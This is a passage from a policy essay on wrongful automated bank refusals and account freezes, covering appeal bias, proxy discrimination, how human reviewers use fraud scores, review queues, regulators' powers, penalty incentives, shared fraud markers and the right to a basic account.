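Counting appeals doesn't solve this, because some groups appeal less often than others, just as some reply less often when a bank follows up a refusal. Suppose a bank wrongly freezes the accounts of 1,000 long-settled customers and 2,000 recent immigrants, out of equally large groups. If 10% of those settled customers appeal and 2% of those immigrants do, the bank receives 100 appeals from settled customers and 40 from immigrants. Anyone who judged by appeals would wrongly conclude that the freezes fell mainly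 on settled customers. Successful appeals can still help to locate a fault. If reviewers reverse 40 of 50 contested freezes made under the same rule, somebody should examine the rule.

A truthful reason may also be a proxy for a protected trait such as religion. Suppose a customer learns on appeal that the bank stopped her payment because of "regular transfers to a high-risk country". This explanation is specific and accurate, but it does not show whether the model penalises the transfers because scams originate there or because the people who make them are mostly Muslim. She may respond by sending less money to her mother, which would lower her risk score and help her avoid refusals, even though the transfers are lawful.

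With a joint proxy, the stated reason may leave out the trait. Suppose a bank refuses payments that score above 90, and the porter's payment scores 93. Her new phone added 8 points and the size of the payment added 6. Another 40 clues from her spending history, which together suggest her religion, added half a point each, for a total of 20 points, more than the phone and the amount combined. A notice that lists the two main reasons will include only the phone and the amount. A notice of the kind suggested by the Dun & Bradstreet ruling might tell her that the payment would have succeeded from her old phone. Both notices would be accurate, since she would have scored 85 without the new phone, but neither would mention the 40 clues.

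## Human review and the powers of supervisors

The reviewer who hears the porter's appeal can release her wages, but he probably won't notice the 40 small clues that raised her score. Most laws on automated decisions still rely on a reviewer like him. Whether he protects customers depends on which refusals reach him, how long he has for each one, and whether anybody outside the bank checks his work.

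A person cannot approve each card decline before it takes effect, because the issuer has only milliseconds to decide. The customer can often use another card, but some refusals are slower and do more lasting harm, such as closing an account, holding wages for more than a day or putting a fraud marker on a shared database. A workable rule would let software stop a payment at once but require a person to decide whether to keep it stopped, close the account or warn other banks.

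*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a human reviewer needs. She must know that she may override the system, and her training should include cases that it got wrong. She must see how confident the system is and what led to its result. Overriding it must not damage her career, as it might if the bank judged staff by cases closed per hour, since a reviewer who stops to phone a customer closes fewer cases. When wages have been frozen, she should also see the customer's earlier pay, any documents he has sent and whether a colleague has already dismissed the same alert.

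The design of the reviewer's screen matters too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If a reviewer can confirm a freeze with one click but must write a paragraph to lift it, more wrongful freezes will probably stand.

### What reviewers do with a score

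The most relevant experiments involved three professional fraud analysts who reviewed real online purchases from one large merchant. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), the analysts reviewed 200 payments with only the payment details and another 200 with the model's fraud score as well. Half of these payments were fraudulent, a far higher share than the analysts would see at work. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with the same analysts, using 500 payments at each stage and the real fraud rate of 15%.

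| | 2021, details only | 2021, with score | 2022, details only | 2022, with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest payments refused | 15.7% | 19.6% | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Fraud caught | 35.9% | 25.0% | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Seconds per payment | 60 | 45 | 79 | 51 |

The score made the analysts faster in both studies, but it made them less accurate in 2021 and more accurate in 2022. The 2022 study is better evidence because its fraud rate was realistic, but the analysts always worked without the score first, so practice may explain some of their improvement. Even with the score, 58% of the payments they refused in 2022 were legitimate, and they missed half of the fraud.

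When Amarasinghe and colleagues listed the six inputs that had most affected a payment's score, the analysts took longer and made no better decisions. They did about as well with sham explanations based on irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address. A law that requires banks to show reviewers the reasons for a score may therefore achieve little by itself. The merchant's software also refused the highest-scoring 3.2% of payments without showing them to anyone.

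Experts in other fields sometimes abandon a correct judgement because a computer disagrees. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice, and in 38 of them (7%) they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so when it was wrong, the experts must have given way to it more than 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make these changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

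People also override good advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review mostly about judges, reports that judges in real courts often override advice. It cites a study in which a defendant's race helped predict when they did so. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), most overrides by lenders are either no better than random or favour groups that are already advantaged. A few people outperform the model, but nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

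A large experiment in Italy and Germany found both problems. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 personnel and banking professionals to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone. Others had advice from a model that used sex and nationality, or from a "fair" model that did not, and were told which kind they had. Participants followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those working alone slightly favoured women, while those with the discriminatory model favoured men.

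Yet even when the model clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. A bank could therefore cite frequent overrides as proof of independent review while the model's bias still influenced its reviewers' decisions. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The stakes in the experiment were a few euros, so it is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their size in a bank.

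A supervisor can test whether reviewers are really checking proposals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers reject a proposal, and planting some wrong proposals to see whether reviewers notice. For example, a bank could add 50 freezes it knows are wrong to each month's queue and block them from taking effect. If reviewers lift only 20 of them, the review is not working. The rejection rate alone is harder to interpret. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding that people intervened less often on the least accurate recommendations, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight.

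### Twenty reviewers and 5,795 refusals

Suppose the million payments in the earlier base-rate example all arrive in one day, and the bank refuses 5,795, of which 4,995 are legitimate. Twenty reviewers who spend ten minutes on each case can review 960 in an eight-hour day, or about 17%. The bank would need 121 reviewers to review every refusal. At 51 seconds per case, the time the fraud analysts took, 11 reviewers would be enough, but they would have no time to telephone a customer or read a payslip.

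Money-laundering alerts usually take longer. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours a day. At that rate, the same 20 people could clear only 360 alerts a day. In one of the paper's scenarios, simple rules generate about 533,000 alerts a day. Analysts could only sample these arbitrarily, which would bias the choice of cases.

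A bank that cannot review every refusal must choose which cases come first. Suppose the 1,000 refusals with the highest scores include 500 frauds, the next 1,795 include 200, and the 3,000 nearest the threshold include 100. Suppose also that 464 refusals, spread evenly across the scores, stopped payments for wages, rent or medicine, and that 400 of those payments were honest. The table shows whose payments the reviewers would reach with a limit of 960 cases.

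| Which cases come first | Honest customers reached | Urgent honest cases reached |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 480 | 38 |
| Random selection | 827 | 66 |
| Nearest the threshold | 928 | 74 |
| Urgent cases, then nearest the threshold | 879 | 400 |

Reviewing the highest-scoring payments first suits a team whose job is to catch criminals, but it reaches the fewest honest customers. It also risks releasing the most fraud. If reviewers missed half of the fraud, as the analysts did, they would release about 240 fraudulent payments from the highest-scoring group, compared with 16 from the group nearest the threshold.

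Reviewing urgent cases first reaches 49 fewer honest customers than starting with cases at the threshold, but 326 more whose need is urgent. Fraudsters would soon learn to write "rent" on a transfer, so the bank should look for better evidence of urgency, such as a monthly payment to the same landlord. It should also review a small random sample every day, or it will learn nothing about the cases that no rule selects. Reviewing only customers who complain is cheaper but neglects groups that rarely appeal.

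Unless supervisors require more, companies may offer human review only to their most valuable customers. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigates business accounts in about three minutes each. The system then decides automatically, except for some managed accounts, where a mistake would do the most damage to a real business. An exception like this would not cover a hospital porter's current account.

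Scheduling analysts better can help as much as hiring more of them. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious outgoing payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, and in the simulation the payment goes through if nobody has reviewed it by then. Matching analysts' shifts to the times when alerts arrive cut the share of alerts that expired unreviewed from 52% to 2%, with no increase in total hours. When there are too few analysts, a deadline like Brazil's lets more fraud through, while an open-ended freeze keeps honest customers waiting.

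Better models can shorten the queue of alerts for human review. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports that a new system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move money, raised the share of genuine alerts from 61% to over 89%. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) says that over 90% of alerts in the field are false, and describes a bank that was testing a model to close some alerts before any investigator saw them. Closing false alerts early spares many honest customers an investigation. But if the model dismissed alerts about settled customers more readily than alerts about immigrants, the queue would be biased before human review began.

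Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes making automation conditional on fresh evidence. A bank could refuse payments automatically in a range of scores only while random audits showed that few enough of those refusals were wrong. Suppose *n* audits find that a share *q* of the refused payments were honest, and the limit is *r*. For one range tested once, the audits are sufficient if *q* is below *r* and

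*n* × [*q* ln(*q*/*r*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *r*))] ≥ ln(1/δ),

where δ is the accepted chance of wrongly permitting automation. Among the 1,000 highest scores above, *q* is 50%. With a limit of 60% and δ of 5%, the bank needs about 147 audits. Because fraud changes, Deng tightens the limit as the evidence ages. If the allowance is one percentage point a week and the audits are four weeks old on average, the limit falls to 56% and the bank needs about 413.

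A limit on wrongful refusals would be demanding. In the example, 86% of refused payments are honest, so a bank subject to a 60% limit would have to send most refusals to human reviewers or approve more payments. In Deng's tests on two sets of card payments, people had to review 24% and 46% of all payments. A large issuer could probably review a much smaller share, since certainty depends on the number of audits, but the method suits account closures better than card declines.

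### Who can inspect whom

A bank's own tests of its reviewers are more useful if a supervisor can repeat them. But the companies involved in a refusal are supervised by different authorities, some of which check only whether the company is financially sound.

| Company | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | The Comptroller, Federal Reserve or FDIC, plus the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at large banks | The ECB or a national supervisor | The Prudential Regulation Authority for soundness, the FCA for treatment of customers |
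| Card network | Banking agencies, as a supplier to banks; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate | Central banks, mainly for the safety of payments | The Bank of England, mainly for the safety of payments |
| Processor | The FTC and state licensing authorities | The national supervisor, if it needs a licence | The FCA, if it needs a licence |
| Model vendor | Mostly through the banks that buy from it | The same, with direct oversight of critical technology suppliers | The same, with direct oversight of critical suppliers |

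Data protection authorities in the EU and UK can also investigate any of these companies' use of personal data. This may be the most useful power when a refusal involves several companies, because they can follow the customer's data from one company to the next.

On 26 March 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, sent warning letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard. None of them is a bank, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, and none was among the nine institutions in the Comptroller's review. In its letter to Visa, the FTC (2026) relied on its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. It is deceptive if it misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Ferguson warned that refusing people because of their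 political or religious views could be unfair or deceptive.

According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the letters cite public reports of debanking by PayPal and Stripe. The letter to Visa criticises networks that "turn a blind eye" when their member banks refuse people, but does not accuse Visa of refusing anyone itself. This would make a network partly responsible for issuers' decisions, which matters because a single network handles payments from thousands of banks.

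The letters are warnings and do not find that any company broke the law. The legal theory also has weaknesses. A company can reserve the right in its terms to refuse anyone, which makes a deception claim harder, though not an unfairness claim. The FTC would also have to show that the customer's views caused the refusal. *The US Federal Trade Commission's Fair Access Mandate Against Debanking* (2026), by the regulatory news service Vixio, cites a $4.9 million settlement with First American Payment Systems as a sign of the risk to companies. But that case was not about debanking, and Ferguson's letter lists it among those about misleading merchants over fees and contract terms.

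The EU's AI Act has the same gap because it exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring. That category brings duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Money-laundering monitoring also falls outside it, because it does not assess creditworthiness. A bank that uses a credit model to refuse someone a loan will therefore have duties that it does not have when it uses a fraud model to freeze the same person's wages. The exemption spares fraud teams from slow paperwork when criminals change their methods. It also invites disputes over any score that a bank uses both to detect fraud and to decide who gets credit.

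US banking supervisors' rules on models do little for refused customers. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with the Comptroller and the FDIC, replaced guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a model that wrongly refuses thousands of honest customers at little cost to the bank may seem low-risk. It also excludes generative AI and the fixed rules that many anti-money-laundering systems still use. It is unclear whether a model like Nubank's, which learns by predicting the next part of a customer's payment history, counts as generative.

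The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. The passages on vendors are the most useful for customers. Under these, banks should understand how the models they buy were designed and what data was used to develop them, and should compare the models' results with what later happens. A supervisor could ask banks to include false refusals in that comparison.

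### The price of a wrongful refusal

Banks now face enforcement for debanking as well as penalties for financial crime, as Vixio describes, but the penalties for financial crime are a much stronger pressure. Suppose an account earns a bank $100 a year, and keeping it open adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 million penalty. The expected penalty is $1,000, so the bank is better off closing the account.

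A $500 fine for wrongful closure would hardly change the bank's incentive to close the account. If one closure in ten led to a fine, the expected fine would be $50, bringing the total cost of closing to $150. The fine would have to reach $9,000 to make keeping the account equally attractive. A *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from penalties if it has taken specified steps, would reduce the expected cost of keeping the account. If a documented review removed 90% of the penalty risk, that cost would fall to $100, and the $500 fine would then be enough to make keeping the account less expensive than closing it.

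Since 2021, US law has protected banks from liability for keeping an account open at the written request of law enforcement. A broader protection could cover any bank that investigated an alert, recorded the facts and kept the customer under closer watch. Banks might then write boilerplate reviews to earn the protection while keeping launderers as customers. Supervisors would have to read a sample of the files and withdraw the protection from banks whose reviews showed no real investigation.

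The crime-control objection is strongest for instant payments, because stolen money disappears quickly. Zeimarani and colleagues report that Brazil's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the value of accepted claims in 2025. In one case, the money left the first accounts within two to four minutes. A bank that hesitates to stop such a payment will seldom get the money back.

A charge for every false refusal would make banks less willing to stop suspicious payments. If the bank in the first section's card example had to pay $10 to each customer it wrongly declined, its threshold for refusing a payment would rise from about a 2% chance of fraud to about 11%, and payments with a 5% chance of fraud would go through. A charge that began only after 24 hours would not discourage the bank from stopping a payment at once, but it would discourage leaving wages frozen for three weeks and give managers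 a reason to hire reviewers.

A cheaper option would be for a supervisor to require each bank to publish how many payments it held, how many accounts it closed, how quickly it reversed its mistakes and how many refusals a person reviewed beforehand. Banks might recategorise cases to make their figures look better, so the supervisor would have to define each type of refusal and check samples. The figures would at least replace the freedom-of-information requests and newspaper stories that now supply much of the evidence.

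### When an error follows the customer

A customer wrongly refused by one bank can usually try another, but this helps only if the banks make different mistakes. Suppose each of five banks wrongly rejects 5% of honest applicants, and their errors are unrelated. The chance that all five reject the same person is 0.05⁵, or about three in ten million. If all five use the same vendor's score and threshold, the chance is one in 20. Among a million honest applicants, all five banks would then reject about 50,000, although each bank's error rate has not changed.

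Supervisors are paying more attention to shared suppliers. *Banks Can't Outsource Judgment to Algorithms*, by the trade publication PYMNTS, describes regulators' concern that problems at a few technology providers could spread across institutions. That concern is mainly about disruption. A supervisor worried about customers would also compare refusals across banks that use the same vendor, to find people they all turn away.

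Shared data can have the same effect as a shared model. In June 2026, FinCEN clarified what banks may share with each other to stop scams (Pape, 2026, *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says*). The Bank Policy Institute welcomed this but wants Congress to write the protection for such sharing into law. There is a good case for sharing, because a money mule caught by one bank can otherwise open an account at another, but mistaken warnings spread as quickly as correct ones.

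In Brazil, a shared fraud marker can have serious consequences for a customer. Before sending a Pix payment, a bank consults a central directory that includes fraud markers from other institutions. A marker lasts five years. Since September 2025, a bank that marks its own customer over a suspicious transaction has had to reject all of that customer's Pix payments, incoming and outgoing, except returns. In September 2026, the central bank made the marking institution responsible for the marker and gave customers a way to contest it, with a decision within seven days.

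Seven days is far better than the years some customers have waited elsewhere, but it is still too long for someone whose rent is due sooner. The directory also needs a rule against circular evidence. If a second bank refuses a customer because of the first bank's marker and then adds its own, a third bank will see two apparently independent suspicions. Each marker should state the fact behind it, and no bank should be able to add one merely because another bank has. When the first bank withdraws its marker, every bank that relied on it should have to reconsider its decision.

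### The basic account as a backstop

If errors can follow a customer to every bank, at least one bank must be required to accept her. The EU right to a basic payment account is meant to ensure this, and the UK's largest banks must offer a basic account to people who do not qualify for an ordinary one.

Many people have used the right to a basic account. Before the EU adopted it in 2014, the European Commission estimated that 58 million people over 15 had no payment account and that about 25 million of them wanted one. The number without an account has since fallen sharply, but the fall cannot all be credited to the law, because wages, benefits and shopping also moved online in those years. The UK had about seven million basic accounts in the early 2020s, according to HM Treasury. An FCA survey in 2024 still found about 900,000 adults without a current account. Some of them did not want one,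 and the survey does not show how many had lost an account because of a false alert.

The right to a basic account is weakest for those people. A bank must refuse to open one if doing so would break money-laundering law, and a fraud marker from another bank may lead it to conclude that it would. EU banks also have up to ten working days to decide on a complete application, which is too long for the porter. With a few exceptions, such as in France, businesses and charities have no such right.

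Banks could offer a more limited account to some of the people they now turn away. In guidelines issued in 2023, the EBA encourages banks to consider restricted services before rejecting a customer as too risky. For example, an account might accept only wages and benefits, up to £2,000 a month, and allow only rent, utility bills and debit card payments, with no foreign transfers. The porter could live on that while her old bank investigated. Someone laundering £100,000 in a month would need 50 such accounts, each in a different person's name and with a plausible employer. Legislators could require banks to offer this account even to a customer with a disputed fraud marker, unless sanctions or a court order forbade it.
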